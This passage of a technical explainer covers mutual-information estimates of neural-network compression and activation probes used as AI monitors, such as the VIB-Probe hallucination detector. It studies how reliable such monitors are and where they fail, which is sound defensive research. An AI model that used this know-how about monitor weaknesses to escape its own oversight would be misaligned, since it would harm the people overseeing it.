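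They point out that this check can fail, because estimates can agree with each other and all be wrong in the same direction. In the worst case, at noise levels around 0.1, avoiding this bias takes at least 2^(0.99d) samples for d neurons. That is about 900,000 samples for 20 neurons. For 4,096 neurons, a plausible width for a language model's activation vector, the number has more than 1,200 digits. They also cite a proof that every good estimator of this entropy needs exponentially many samples in the worst case, so the problem is not specific to their method.

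### Same-class points draw together

A single neuron can show why the information falls. Goldfeld and colleagues trained a tanh neuron with noise of σ = 0.01 on four inputs, with −3, −1 and 1 in one class and 3 in the other. The neuron learned a bias of about −2.3 times its weight. The table gives the outputs before noise and the information that remains after it, both calculated from that bias.

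| Weight | Outputs for −3, −1 and 1 | Output for 3 | Information about the input |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0, 0 | 0 | 0 bits |
| 0.3 | −0.92, −0.76, −0.37 | 0.21 | 2.0 bits |
| 1 | −1.00, −1.00, −0.86 | 0.60 | 1.5 bits |
| 3 | −1.00, −1.00, −1.00 | 0.97 | 0.8 bits |

At a weight of 0.3, the outputs are far apart compared with the noise, so the noisy output identifies all four inputs. As the weight grows, the outputs for the three inputs of the same class move closer together near −1 until the noise hides their differences. The remaining 0.8 bits identify only the input's class. Without noise, the true information would be 2 bits at every weight except zero.

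The same thing happened in the noisy version of the 2017 network, with σ = 0.005. In its three-neuron layer, the estimated information rose while the points spread out, then fell once they began to cluster, around epoch 80. Saturating neurons later pushed the clusters into opposite corners of the cube of possible outputs. Saturation isn't required, however, since a purely linear version with 89% test accuracy also formed clusters and lost information.

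To test the explanation, Goldfeld and colleagues retrained the tanh network with a penalty that kept its weight matrices close to orthonormal, which stops most neurons from saturating. The tight clusters disappeared, and so did the compression, apart from small fluctuations at the start. Test accuracy was 98%, against 97% without the penalty. The unpenalized network's test loss began to rise at around epoch 3,200, while two of its layers were compressing. The penalized network's test loss showed no such rise. This is a single comparison on a toy task, and the researchers conclude only that compression and generalization may not be causally related. Still, it is some evidence against the view that compression prevents overfitting, because the penalty reduced overfitting while removing compression.

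When the team doubled the noise to 0.01, the points still clustered but the information fell only slightly. The larger noise had hidden most of the differences within each class from the start, so clustering had little information left to remove, and moving the classes apart added information. Whether a chart shows compression therefore depends partly on the noise level the researcher picks.

These results also explain the charts of networks without noise. Binned entropy falls when the activation vectors gather in fewer bins, so it measures clustering. In Goldfeld and colleagues' noisy networks, binned entropy rose and fell with the estimated information, although the values differed. Goldfeld and Polyanskiy say "there is nothing here to estimate" in the deterministic networks, since the true information is known in advance.

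Binned entropy stops working as a measure of clustering in wide layers. Goldfeld and colleagues used only two bins per neuron for an MNIST classifier trained with dropout, but the entropy still stayed close to its maximum of ln 10,000 ≈ 9.2 nats in all layers throughout training, because almost every image had its own combination of bins. The distances between activation vectors did show clustering. After one epoch, the two fully connected layers already placed images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits.

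### Multiplying a layer by ten

Since these estimates depend on distances, they also depend on the scale of the activations. That is why shrinking the weight of a linear neuron could cut its estimate from 0.5 to 0.007 bits without changing what the network computes. Starting from the same neuron, with a weight of 1 and noise of σ = 1 added only for the measurement, multiply the weight by c instead and divide the next layer's weight by c. The estimate becomes

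½·log₂(1 + c²),

which is 3.3 bits for c = 10 and 6.6 bits for c = 100. Enlarging the bins or the kernel has the same effect as shrinking the layer, as Geiger points out, so either choice can produce apparent compression. Amjad and Geiger recommend matching the bins or noise to the spread of the activations, so that rescaling alone cannot improve the score.

If the noise is part of the network, rescaling changes the signal that the next layer receives. That layer gets (10x + noise)/10, which is x plus a tenth of the noise, so the signal is cleaner and the network can use the 3.3 bits of information. A network can therefore reduce the effect of its noise by increasing its weights. Tanh limits how far this can go, but ReLU does not. In Goldfeld and colleagues' ReLU networks, some points piled up at zero while others kept moving further out, and the information stayed roughly constant. A monitor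 with noise in its own code could reduce the effect of that noise in the same way unless something limits the code's magnitude.

### Geiger's review of the literature

Geiger explains reported compression as activation vectors shrinking or clustering. This explanation fits most of the 20 lines of research in the review, because most of the estimators respond to how close together the vectors lie. Chelombiev and colleagues' adaptive methods largely rule out shrinking but not clustering. The explanation fits less clearly when estimates rely on a second, generative network, such as the one that reconstructed images from hidden layers.

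Information planes made with different estimators are therefore not comparable, even though their axes have the same labels, and some of the published disagreement about compression may be only apparent. Geiger also found estimates that cannot be correct measurements of information. In a network studied by Schiemer and Ye, a layer of two neurons feeds a layer of 12, and the estimated information about the input is higher in the later layer throughout training. The data processing inequality rules this out, because the later layer receives the input only through those two neurons. The estimate is higher because the wider layer has more bins.

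In another case, Fang and colleagues reported that the last layer of a digit classifier with 96.9% accuracy had about 1 bit of information about the label. Fano's inequality, which links error rates to information, requires at least about 3 bits for that accuracy on ten equally common classes.

Six of the tabulated studies, including one that Shwartz-Ziv co-wrote, argue against a causal link between compression and good generalization. The 2017 paper and a study by Cheng and colleagues argue for one, Chelombiev and colleagues have evidence on both sides, and most of the others make no claim. Seven of the 20 studies used the same 12-digit task, so they are not all independent evidence. A stronger argument against the link is that wide and convolutional layers often keep almost every example distinct and still classify well. Some networks are invertible by design, so they lose no information,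 and they still reach state-of-the-art accuracy, so compression of the total information cannot be necessary for good generalization.

Geiger's review called for more work on networks whose information is finite. Nothnagel and Geiger (2026) followed up in *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks*, training 375 networks on four datasets, with hidden neurons that output only 0 or 1. Information can really disappear in these networks, and in a large majority of the experiments, the layers' information ended at least 25% below its peak. In one digit classifier, a layer finished slightly above log₂ 10 ≈ 3.3 bits, which suggests that its states had mostly collapsed to one pattern per digit. But compressed layers did not consistently go with better accuracy on new examples, and the relationship changed with the task, the architecture and the regularization.

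### Quoting bits for wide activations

Sample size alone can produce a high estimate of information. Nothnagel and Geiger illustrate this with 1,000 samples of independent random binary digits. Twenty fair digits have an entropy of 20 bits, but counting the observed patterns gives about 10, because almost every sample is unique and the estimate cannot exceed log₂ 1,000. They consider counts reliable for at most seven binary neurons with about 800 samples, or ten with 10,000. With 10,000 prompts, the ceiling is 13.3 bits, so an estimate that a layer carries 13 bits about its prompt may reflect little more than the size of the test set.

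More sophisticated estimators raise these limits only under certain conditions. *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation* (2026) found that no estimator was best overall. Nearest-neighbour methods did well when the data had few dimensions and the mutual information was low, but they failed on raw high-dimensional data. Variational methods needed exponentially more samples as the true mutual information increased, and often needed compressed inputs to work well.

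*Accurate Estimation of Mutual Information in High Dimensional Data* (2025) gives more optimistic results. If a few underlying variables account for the dependence, the number of samples needed depends on how many such variables there are rather than on the length of the vectors. On synthetic data with 500 dimensions, as few as 256 samples were enough. A few variables might account for the dependence between activations and a single yes-or-no label. They are much less likely to account for the dependence between activations and the prompt, which the last-token vector identifies exactly.

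Anyone who reports bits of information about the input should therefore state the estimator, the number of samples, and the noise or bin width relative to the spread of the activations. They should also say whether the model or monitor applies that noise or rounding when it runs. If it doesn't, the figure is at best a measure of clustering and puts no limit on what a later classifier could extract.

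Information about the label is much easier to estimate. It cannot exceed the label's entropy, H(Y), which is at most 1 bit for a yes-or-no label. Any probe provides a lower bound, equal to H(Y) minus the probe's average log loss. The log loss for each case is −log₂ of the probability the probe gave to the correct label. If half the cases are positive and the loss on new cases averages 0.6 bits, the activations carry at least 0.4 bits about the label, apart from sampling error. Multiplying the activations by ten does not change this figure, provided the probe's weights are divided by ten.

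## Measuring compression in language models during pretraining

Counting occupied bins fails in layers that are thousands of numbers wide, because nearly every input gets its own combination of bins. In *Learning is Forgetting*, Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026) used a softer count that works at this width. They reported that large language models follow the two-phase path described in 2017 during pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict the next token. They also found that more compressed models do better on benchmarks, though both results depend on what the new estimator measures.

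### The soft-entropy estimator

Conklin introduced the method in a thesis, *Information Structure in Mappings* (2025). It takes one token's vector at one layer and divides it by its length, which leaves only its direction, u. It then computes the cosine of the angle between u and each of n random directions, w₁ to wₙ. A softmax turns the cosines into shares that add up to 1:

qᵢ = exp(u·wᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(u·wⱼ/τ)

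The softmax spreads each vector over several directions, giving the largest shares to the nearest ones, whereas ordinary binning puts the whole vector in one bin. The estimator averages the shares over all tokens in a sample and takes the entropy of that average. Dividing by log n gives a figure between 0 and 1, and averaging over all layers gives one figure for the whole model.

The temperature, τ, controls how sharply the softmax concentrates weight on the nearest directions. Conklin and colleagues used n = 100 directions and set τ to roughly 1/√(2d·ln n) for vectors of d numbers, which is about 0.0046 for their largest model (d = 5,120). It has to be this small because random directions in a space with 5,120 dimensions are almost perpendicular, with cosines typically around 0.014.

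To get mutual information, they repeat the calculation using only the tokens that share a label x, and subtract:

I(X;T) = H(T) − Σ p(x)·H(T|X=x)

A two-dimensional example shows what affects the estimate. Suppose there are four reference directions at right angles and τ is 0.5. The text contains two equally common words, each with its own fixed vector, and the first word's vector lies along a reference direction. In every row of the table, the vector identifies the word, so the true information is always 1 bit. The estimates are in bits, before division by log n.

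| Vectors for the two words | True information | Soft-entropy estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Opposite directions | 1 bit | 0.69 bits |
| 20 degrees apart | 1 bit | 0.02 bits |
| Same direction, one twice as long | 1 bit | 0 bits |

The estimate therefore measures how widely the vectors for different words differ in angle. It also takes less computation than binning every number separately, which would be very demanding for the largest model because it produces about 168 million numbers for a text of 512 tokens. The soft estimator needs only one run of the model over the sample, and its reference directions do not depend on the data.

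### Two phases in OLMo2

The team applied the estimator to OLMo2, a family of open models whose developers released checkpoints, or saved copies, from throughout pretraining. They sampled 10,000 texts from C4, a broad crawl of the web, and cut each to at most 512 tokens. Ideally, the input X would be all the text up to a given token, and the output Y would be all the text after it. But most long sequences occur only once, so the team limited X and Y to the same short length, from one to four tokens.

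In the model with 7 billion parameters, information about both input and output rose early in training. Information about the input then fell slowly for most of the remaining run, while information about the output held steady. The fall began roughly when the model's prediction error started to level off, as the 2017 theory predicts. With sequences of three or four tokens, both quantities fell in the second phase. The team attributes this to the similarity between preceding and following text in language, which makes it hard for a model to compress one without the other.

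The 32-billion-parameter model followed a similar path. The 1-billion-parameter model completed the first phase but then oscillated while drifting slowly away from the team's bound on optimal compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that a model needs a certain size to compress data of a given complexity.

Results from other model families complicate the explanation based on model size. SmolLM2, with 1.7 billion parameters, behaved much like the smallest OLMo2 model. But in the Pythia family, the 1.4-billion-parameter model showed both phases, while the 6.9-billion-parameter model was still expanding late in training. The Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, against 4 trillion for the smallest OLMo2 model, so the team considers the larger Pythia model undertrained. The amount of training data may therefore matter as much as size, but too few model families have public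 checkpoints to separate the two effects.

The two-phase pattern in the 7-billion-parameter model was fairly robust. It also appeared with 50 reference directions instead of 100 and with two other datasets in place of C4.

### Compression and benchmark scores

The team compared 47 finished open models from six families. They called information about the input "complexity" and information about the output "expressivity", and defined "optimality" as expressivity divided by complexity. They also used 10,000 samples from Tulu, a set of paired answers, to measure preference information, which is how much the vectors reveal about whether human raters preferred or rejected an answer. The table gives rank correlations with average scores on six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and instruction following.

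| Measure | Correlation with benchmark scores |
|---|---|
| Complexity, single tokens | −0.38 |
| Expressivity, single tokens | 0.08 |
| Optimality ratio, single tokens | 0.52 |
| Preference information | 0.76 |

The models that scored better tended to carry less information about the current token, but expressivity alone had no significant relationship with scores. Preference information predicted performance on the instruction-following benchmark (correlation 0.39), but the optimality ratio did not (0.07).

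These correlations don't show that compression improves a model, because the researchers didn't make a model compress more and then test whether its scores rose. A developer with better data and more computing power might produce models that are both more compressed and more capable. The team calculated correlations that control for parameter count, but these don't account for differences in data and training methods, and models from one family are not independent cases. The team raises a more specific explanation for the preference result. The preferred answers in Tulu are often the more correct ones, so a model that distinguishes them well should also do well on tests of knowledge. Conklin and colleagues propose using the ratio to decide when to stop pretraining or which checkpoint to keep, but they have not tested either use.

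### How the estimate fares against the earlier objections

Unlike the earlier information planes, this method can't show apparent compression from rescaling alone, because multiplying a layer's vectors by ten doesn't change the angles between them. The estimator also ignores anything that a model stores in the lengths of its vectors. The team cites evidence that length mostly reflects how common a word is, but a linear probe computes w·h + b from the original vector, so it can use differences in length that the estimator discards.

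The objection about clustering still applies. The estimator is a soft form of binning, so its result depends on the number of directions and on τ, neither of which the model uses in its computation. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that the last layer's vector at each token almost surely identifies all the text so far, so the true information about the current token stays at its maximum throughout training. The second phase instead reduces the angular separation between the vectors for different tokens.

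Different prompts still produce measurably different last-token vectors in finished models. Nikolaou and colleagues compared 100,000 prompts in Llama-3.1-8B and found that the closest two vectors were 0.001 apart in the first layer and 0.62 apart in the last. Rounding the model's weights to 4 bits did not make any vectors coincide.

Conklin and colleagues state that they estimate entropy only with respect to a particular sample, not the entropy of a model's true distribution of vectors, and that the value of the estimates lies in comparing models on the same data. This is a reasonable defence of the comparisons, but it doesn't support reading the title literally, to mean that a model has forgotten anything that no longer shows up in the estimate.

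The claim that models approach optimal compression has a separate weakness. The team treats a ratio of 1 as the bound, because a layer cannot carry more information about the output than about the input it came from. They acknowledge that this bound is looser than the true bottleneck curve, which they could not compute for vocabularies above 50,000 tokens. The difference can be large. In the earlier example of invented entities, the exact copy and the copy with one flip in ten both lie on the true curve, so no other code with as many bits about the activations carries more information about the label. But their ratios of label information to information about the activations are only 0.28 and 0.33.

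The bound also may not hold when X is a short sequence. It requires X to be everything that the layer's vector depends on, but a vector in the middle of a text also depends on words outside a one-token or three-token window. A layer could ignore the current token, predict the next one from earlier words, and so exceed the bound.

Rare sequences also push the ratio towards 1. If every four-token sequence in the sample occurred only once, each conditional entropy would come from a single vector, whether the team grouped vectors by the preceding or the following text. The two information estimates would then be equal, whatever the model had learned. This effect may partly explain why the team found that models come closer to the bound with wider contexts. The team describes its four-token estimates as noisy for lack of data, but found that estimates for up to three tokens settled after about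 5,000 texts.

### Reconstructing a layer's input

A more direct way to find out what a layer discards is to try to reconstruct its input from its output. Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026) did this for nine image-recognition networks in *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*. Each layer in these networks applies its filters to one small patch at a time. For each layer, the team collected patches from 40,000 images, ran them through the layer, and fitted a linear decoder to recover the patches from the outputs. Their score, R², is the share of the variation in patches from 8,000 other images that the decoder reproduces.

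In seven of the nine networks, the first layer whose filters cover more than one position had an R² close to 1.0, while the last such layer had an R² of only 0.1 to 0.4. A comparison with untrained weights suggests that learning contributes little to this apparent progressive compression. When the team replaced a layer's weights with random ones and fed it the same patches, the average R² was usually slightly higher. Across 13 trained networks, including four trained on smaller images, the average difference in R² (trained minus random) ranged from −0.103 to +0.039 and was negative in ten.

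The best predictor of R² was the number of directions in which the patches varied, relative to the layer's number of outputs. A layer with too few outputs loses detail, trained or not. Training still matters indirectly, because earlier layers determine what later ones receive.

These figures don't transfer directly to language models. They also describe each layer's own input, not the original image, and they are lower bounds, since larger decoders recovered more from the narrowest layers. R² and mutual information can disagree about which layer keeps more. Spiridonov and colleagues calculated the information exactly in a Gaussian model of one layer, where the trained filters carried 206 bits and random filters carried 261. In two deeper layers, the trained filters again carried fewer bits, but they allowed better reconstruction at low noise. R² is higher when a layer keeps the directions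 in which its input varies most, but a monitor may need a signal in a direction that varies very little.

For language models, the closest comparison is an attempt to recover the input text. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, Słowikowski and Majewski (2026) reconstructed ten-token prompts from the last-layer vectors of GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. For each position, they adjusted an artificial input vector until it produced nearly the observed output, then tested the closest real tokens. On C4 text, a quick search recovered 35% of prompts exactly. Allowing more steps and more candidate tokens raised this to 66.9%, then 97.5%. All three settings used the same kind of vector and differed only in decoding effort, so a failed reconstruction is weak evidence that the information is gone.

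### A bottleneck theory without the hidden layer

Some researchers have tried to repair the compression term instead of the estimator. Westphal, Hailes and Musolesi (2025), in *A Generalized Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning*, replace it with a quantity based on synergy, the information that inputs provide only in combination. For N input features, their complexity term is

C = (1/2N)·Σᵢ [ I(X₋ᵢ;Q) + I(Xᵢ;Q) ],

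where Xᵢ is one feature, X₋ᵢ is all the others, and Q combines the network's output with the correct label in a way that gives more weight to correct predictions. The objective is to minimize −I(output;Y) + β·C.

Suppose there are two random binary inputs and the network always gives the correct answer, so Q is the label. If the label is a copy of the first input, that input alone provides 1 bit about the label and the second provides none, so C is 0.5. If the label is 1 only when the inputs differ, neither input alone provides any information about it, so C is 0. The standard compression term would be 1 bit in both cases if the layer carried only the answer. The new term therefore penalizes reliance on single features rather than the number of bits kept about the input.

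Westphal and colleagues report that their measure shows compression with all five activation functions they tried, including ReLU, while the standard measure showed it only with tanh. They also prove that their objective is never lower than the original bottleneck objective when both are written as quantities to maximize. But the proof assumes perfect training accuracy, and a high value of their objective does not imply a high value of the original. The new term can still become infinite if a single feature, or all the features but one, determines a continuous output exactly.

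The estimates are also still sensitive to method. The main results use 30 or 40 bins. The dynamics of large image networks were no longer interpretable with a kernel estimator, and a third estimator gave uninterpretable dynamics for both the image networks and BERT, a language model. For the image networks, the team used 5,000 pictures, each reduced to 50 components. With 30 bins for each of the 49 components in X₋ᵢ, almost every picture probably has its own combination of bins, so the estimate of I(X₋ᵢ;Q) is just the entropy of Q.

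The more basic limitation for a monitor is that C uses only the network's inputs, outputs and labels, so it cannot show what information remains in the hidden-layer activations.

### The entropy of pooled values

Some papers report an entropy that involves neither an input nor a label. In *When Shallow Wins*, Sahoo, Chadha and colleagues (2026) studied how Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, solves problems without writing out its reasoning. For each layer, they pooled the individual activation values from many problems, sampled up to 10,000 of them, rescaled them to between 0 and 1, and sorted them into 50 bins. The entropy of this histogram was 1.4 to 2.5 in the middle layers and 0.3 to 0.9 in the late ones. Sahoo and colleagues interpreted the drop as the compression that bottleneck theory predicts.

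Mutual information depends on which activations go with which input, and pooling discards that pairing. Shuffling the values at random among the problems would leave the histogram unchanged but remove the information the activations carry about their problems.

The rescaling also makes the entropy sensitive to extreme values. Suppose 9,999 values are spread evenly between −1 and 1. With 50 bins, their entropy is close to the maximum of 5.64 bits. Adding a single value of 100 stretches the range so much that all the others land in the first bin, and the entropy falls to about 0.001 bits. A few extreme activations could therefore produce the reported drop, and Sahoo and colleagues found that activations grow much larger in the same late layers. Their entropy measure also had almost no correlation with whether the model's answer was right (−0.06).

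### Looking for one signal in one layer

Conklin's estimator at least tracks which vectors go with which label, but someone building a monitor needs a much narrower answer than it provides. In a companion article, *I am, myself, a lossy compression*, Conklin argues that we should ask whether a language model's compression preserved the right structure, not whether the model memorized a particular fact. A monitor, however, depends on a particular fact, such as whether the name in the current sentence is invented, and on whether a probe can read that fact from the layer where the operator collects A.

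A whole-model figure could easily miss such a signal. If a behaviour occurs in 1% of cases, even a layer that identifies it perfectly carries only 0.081 bits about it. The soft-entropy scale with 100 directions has a maximum of 6.64 bits, so the signal is about 1% of the scale, and averaging over dozens of layers dilutes it further. The 100 directions also span less than 2% of the dimensions in the largest OLMo2 model. A signal that changes a vector only at right angles to all of them, without changing the vector's length, does not affect the estimate.

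The preference measurement is the study's closest equivalent to testing a monitor, because it uses a label that someone chose. Someone building a monitor could make the same measurement at each layer, using the behaviour to be flagged as the label. A clearly positive result on enough data would be encouraging, but a result near zero would not show that the signal is absent.

A more direct way to answer the question is to train a probe on that layer and test it on new cases. If the probe fails, the cause may be too few labels, the wrong layer, or a signal that a linear probe cannot extract. Nikolaou and colleagues rule out only one explanation for a failure, that the model has lost the text. This helps only a little, because someone who recovered the text would still have to look up whether the name in it was real.

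## A hallucination detector trained with a variational bottleneck

VIB-Probe, which researchers at Fudan University published in 2026, is a probe trained with a compression penalty in its loss. It monitors vision-language models, which answer questions about images, and flags answers that describe things the image does not show. VIB stands for variational information bottleneck, a method that replaces the two information terms in the bottleneck loss with quantities a computer can calculate. Whether the penalty guarantees anything depends on what those quantities bound and on whether the detector works the same way in use as in training.

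### Two bounds that make the loss computable

Alemi, Fischer and colleagues (2016) introduced the method in *Deep Variational Information Bottleneck*. An encoder network maps the activations a to a probability distribution over codes, p(z|a), and draws a code z from it. A decoder network takes only z as input and estimates the probability of each label, q(y|z). Ideally, training would minimize −I(Z;Y) + β·I(A;Z), but the first term depends on the true probability of each label given the code, p(y|z), and the second on the overall distribution of codes, p(z). Nobody can calculate either for a large network.

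For the label term, the substitute is the decoder's average log loss, also called cross-entropy:

average of −log q(y|z) = H(Y|Z) + average of D(p(y|z)‖q(y|z)).

A divergence is never negative, so the cross-entropy is at least H(Y|Z), the uncertainty about the label that remains given the code. Since I(Z;Y) = H(Y) − H(Y|Z), the code carries at least H(Y) minus the cross-entropy in information about the label. Lowering the cross-entropy raises this bound, which is the same one that any probe gives for activations.

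The compression term, I(A;Z), is the average divergence of p(z|a) from p(z). Alemi and colleagues replace the unknown p(z) with a fixed distribution r(z), called the prior, usually a standard normal distribution. Writing log(p(z|a)/r(z)) as log(p(z|a)/p(z)) + log(p(z)/r(z)) and averaging gives

average of D(p(z|a)‖r(z)) = I(A;Z) + D(p(z)‖r(z)).

The left side is computable, and the last term is a gap that cannot be negative. The computable penalty is therefore never smaller than the true information. The training loss adds the two substitutes:

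average of −log q(y|z) + β · average of D(p(z|a)‖r(z)).

Apart from the constant H(Y), this is an upper bound on the original bottleneck loss. The bounds hold for averages over the full data distribution, but training averages over a finite sample. On handwritten digits, Alemi and colleagues found that letting the code carry more information about the image increased its information about the label on training images, but not necessarily on test images.

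### What each number in the code costs

For each number in the code, the encoder outputs a mean μ and a standard deviation σ. The code is z = μ + σε, where ε is fresh standard normal noise. With a standard normal prior, each number adds

½(μ² + σ² − ln σ² − 1)

nats to the penalty. For μ = 1 and σ = 0.5, this is ½(1 + 0.25 + 1.386 − 1) = 0.82 nats, or 1.18 bits. The cost is zero only when μ = 0 and σ = 1, which makes the number pure noise.

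This penalty can substantially exceed the information the code carries. Suppose the encoder maps two equally likely activation vectors to μ = 1 and μ = −1, both with σ = 0.5. The penalty is 1.18 bits, although knowing which of the two vectors was encoded provides at most 1 bit. The code carries about 0.91 bits, and the other 0.27 arise because the codes cluster around two values instead of following the prior. If the encoder gave μ = 1 for both vectors, the code would carry no information, but the penalty would still be 1.18 bits.

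The formula also shows why the encoder needs noise. Halving σ from 0.5 to 0.25 raises the KL divergence from 1.18 to 2.05 bits, and each further halving adds about one more bit. As σ approaches zero, the divergence grows without limit, which matches the infinite information in noise-free networks with continuous inputs.

Noisy ReLU networks could make their noise negligible by producing larger outputs. Here the prior has a fixed scale, so an encoder that does the same incurs a much larger KL penalty. Raising μ from 1 to 10 while leaving σ at 0.5 increases the penalty from 0.82 to 50.3 nats.

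### Earlier results with frozen image features

One experiment by Alemi and colleagues closely resembles a monitor. They trained a new classifier on the 1,536 activations just below the output of a frozen image classifier. The new classifier used a noisy code of 1,024 numbers. The images came from ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes.

| Classifier | Information in the code (upper bound) | Accuracy |
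|---|---|---|
| Noisy code, β = 0.01 | about 45 bits | 80.12% |
| Noisy code, β = 0 | over 10,000 bits | 78.87% |
| Same network without noise or penalty | – | 78.75% |
| Original final layer of the frozen network | – | 80.4% |

The penalty improved the new classifier's accuracy by more than a percentage point while removing nearly all of the measured information. But the original network's final layer, a linear classifier that reads all 1,536 numbers, was still slightly more accurate. Alemi and colleagues attributed the shortfall to insufficient training or poorly chosen settings.

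Alemi and colleagues also compared the method with ordinary regularizers on the MNIST digits. The bottleneck network misclassified 1.13% of test images, against 1.34% with dropout and 1.38% with no regularization. A penalty on overconfident predictions gave 1.36% in their tests, but its inventors had reported 1.17% with slightly different settings. The difference between 1.13% and 1.17% is four of the 10,000 test images. Alemi and colleagues did not claim to have found the best regularizer, and wrote that this would take many more experiments to show.

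On MNIST, the error rose sharply when β exceeded about 0.01, because the code could no longer hold the 3.3 bits needed to distinguish ten digits. When β was very small, the encoder reduced σ almost to zero and the network overfitted.

### How VIB-Probe works

*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) applies the method to attention heads, the units in each layer that gather information from other tokens. It records the output of every head in every layer, before the layer mixes these outputs. LLaVA-v1.5-7B, one of the models monitored, has 32 layers with 32 heads each, and each head outputs 128 numbers, so A is a set of 131,072 numbers for a single token.

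The encoder reduces these through layers of 1,024, 512 and 256 neurons, followed by two further blocks. It outputs a mean and a standard deviation for each of the 256 numbers in the code, and a linear classifier converts the code into the probability of a hallucination. During training, β rises gradually to a maximum of 0.0003. The detector reads the activations at the last answer token for yes-or-no answers, and at the end of each sentence or annotated passage for longer text.

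The team tested the detector on four models (MiniGPT-4, LLaVA-v1.5, LLaVA-v1.6 and Qwen2.5-VL) using four benchmarks. POPE contains questions about whether an object appears in an image, and AMBER also covers attributes and relations. M-HalDetect contains detailed descriptions in which experts have marked errors, and about a quarter of the passages contain an error. COCO-Caption uses captions of everyday photographs, checked against lists of the objects in each photograph.

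The table gives the area under the precision-recall curve, or AUPRC, multiplied by 100 and averaged over the four models. Precision is the share of flagged cases that are hallucinations, and recall is the share of hallucinations that the detector flags. Random guessing scores the percentage of cases that are hallucinations, which is about 25 on M-HalDetect. DHCP, the strongest competitor, is a small classifier trained on attention patterns between text and image.

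| Benchmark | Probe on the last layer | DHCP | VIB-Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| POPE | 94.14 | 94.25 | 95.56 |
| AMBER | 74.30 | 82.95 | 84.28 |
| M-HalDetect | 70.54 | 78.52 | 80.41 |
| COCO-Caption | 62.64 | 64.73 | 67.29 |

VIB-Probe's average lead over DHCP is 1.3 to 2.6 points. It came first in 30 of 32 comparisons, counting each model, benchmark and metric separately (the team also reported AUC). Both exceptions were on Qwen2.5-VL, where DHCP had a slightly higher AUPRC on POPE and the last-layer probe had a slightly higher AUC on COCO-Caption.

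The detectors differ in their inputs as well as in how they compress them, so these comparisons do not isolate the bottleneck's effect. The choice of layers alone had a large effect. Restricting VIB-Probe to the upper half of LLaVA-v1.5's layers, with the penalty still in place, lowered its AUPRC on M-HalDetect from 82.35 to 65.94.

VIB-Probe's lead over methods that use only the model's output probabilities is much larger, but those methods were simple. For instance, the average entropy of the next-token predictions had an AUC of 0.57 on M-HalDetect, against 0.87 for VIB-Probe. In *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses*, Li, Ma and Wang (2026) built a stronger baseline for language models by combining the output information available when a model answers. Adding hidden states raised its AUC by only about 0.004 on open-ended generation and 0.039 on multiple-choice questions.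 Without a similar baseline for vision-language models, it is hard to know how much VIB-Probe gains from reading activations.

### Whose hallucinations the detector read

Only one of the 16 pairings of model and benchmark, LLaVA-v1.5 on COCO-Caption, tested the detector on text written by the monitored model. According to the appendix to *VIB-Probe*, the researchers constructed both a correct and a hallucinated response to each POPE and AMBER question. M-HalDetect comes with ready-made descriptions, and LLaVA-v1.5 wrote the captions for COCO-Caption. When LLaVA-v1.5 was monitored on its own captions, VIB-Probe scored 66.51, against 64.99 for DHCP.

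The other 15 pairings show that a model's activations reveal whether a supplied statement matches an image. This is useful evidence, but a monitor has to recognize errors in the model's own statements, and the model's activations may be different when it makes those errors.

The team ran the detector on live output in a separate experiment on reducing hallucinations. When a token's score exceeded a threshold, the system weakened the attention heads that contributed most to the score and generated the token again. The share of LLaVA-v1.5's captions that mentioned at least one object that wasn't in the image fell from 59.3% to 44.9%. PAI, a method that increases the model's attention to the image without using a detector, lowered it to 46.7%. The experiment measured detection and intervention together, so it doesn't show how many errors the detector caught.

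### New benchmarks and altered images

To test whether the detector works on data unlike its training data, Zhang, Wu and colleagues trained it on the part of POPE in which the absent objects are common ones, then tested it on the rest of POPE and the other benchmarks. On M-HalDetect, the last-layer probe's performance fell by 32.4%, and VIB-Probe's fell by less. The team concluded that the bottleneck had extracted signals of hallucination that do not depend on the dataset.

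They also rotated, blurred, brightened or darkened test images, while training only on the originals. The table gives AUPRC for LLaVA-v1.5.

| Detector | POPE, original images | POPE, altered images | COCO-Caption, original images | COCO-Caption, altered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probe on the last layer | 94.50 | 77.46 | 62.56 | 54.10 |
| DHCP | 94.53 | 83.63 | 64.99 | 58.58 |
| VIB-Probe | 96.96 | 87.30 | 66.51 | 64.81 |

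VIB-Probe's score fell the least on both benchmarks, and its lead over DHCP on COCO-Caption grew from 1.5 to 6.2 points. For an operator, this is more encouraging than the small lead on unaltered images. But the team did not run either test on a version of VIB-Probe without the penalty, so the advantage could come from reading every layer rather than from the penalty. A disturbance that badly affects one layer's activations may affect others less.

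### Removing the penalty

Only one experiment, an ablation, isolates the penalty. The team removed the penalty but kept the encoder and classifier, training them on the cross-entropy alone.

| Model | Benchmark | With penalty | Without penalty | Last-layer probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | POPE | 96.96 | 88.32 | 94.50 |
| LLaVA-v1.5 | M-HalDetect | 82.35 | 71.91 | 69.80 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | POPE | 96.40 | 92.11 | 95.89 |
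| Qwen2.5-VL | M-HalDetect | 80.79 | 67.34 | 71.13 |

Removing the penalty lowered the detector's scores by 4 to 13 points, much more than VIB-Probe's lead over DHCP, so the penalty clearly helped this detector. Zhang, Wu and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck constraint is crucial to their gains. They describe the version without the penalty as comparable to the last-layer probe, but it did worse than that probe in three of the four cases, by as much as 6 points.

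When a large classifier does worse than a much simpler one, overfitting is a likely cause. If the encoder reads all the head outputs as one long vector, its first layer alone has about 134 million weights for LLaVA-v1.5. For M-HalDetect, the team trained on 2,560 of the 3,200 descriptions in the official validation set, with several annotated passages per description. A network that large can easily memorize so few examples, and almost any effective regularizer might recover some of the lost performance.

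The team tested no other regularizer, such as dropout, different strengths of weight decay, or a shorter code without a penalty. AdamW, the algorithm they used to adjust the weights, has a built-in weight-decay setting, but they do not report its value. They also do not report results for other values of β or for repeated runs with different random seeds. Drops of 8 to 13 points are probably too large to come from the choice of seed, but a lead of 1 or 2 points over DHCP might not be. They describe training and validation sets but no separate test set. If they chose settings using the validation scores, those scores are somewhat too high.

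### Which ingredient helps

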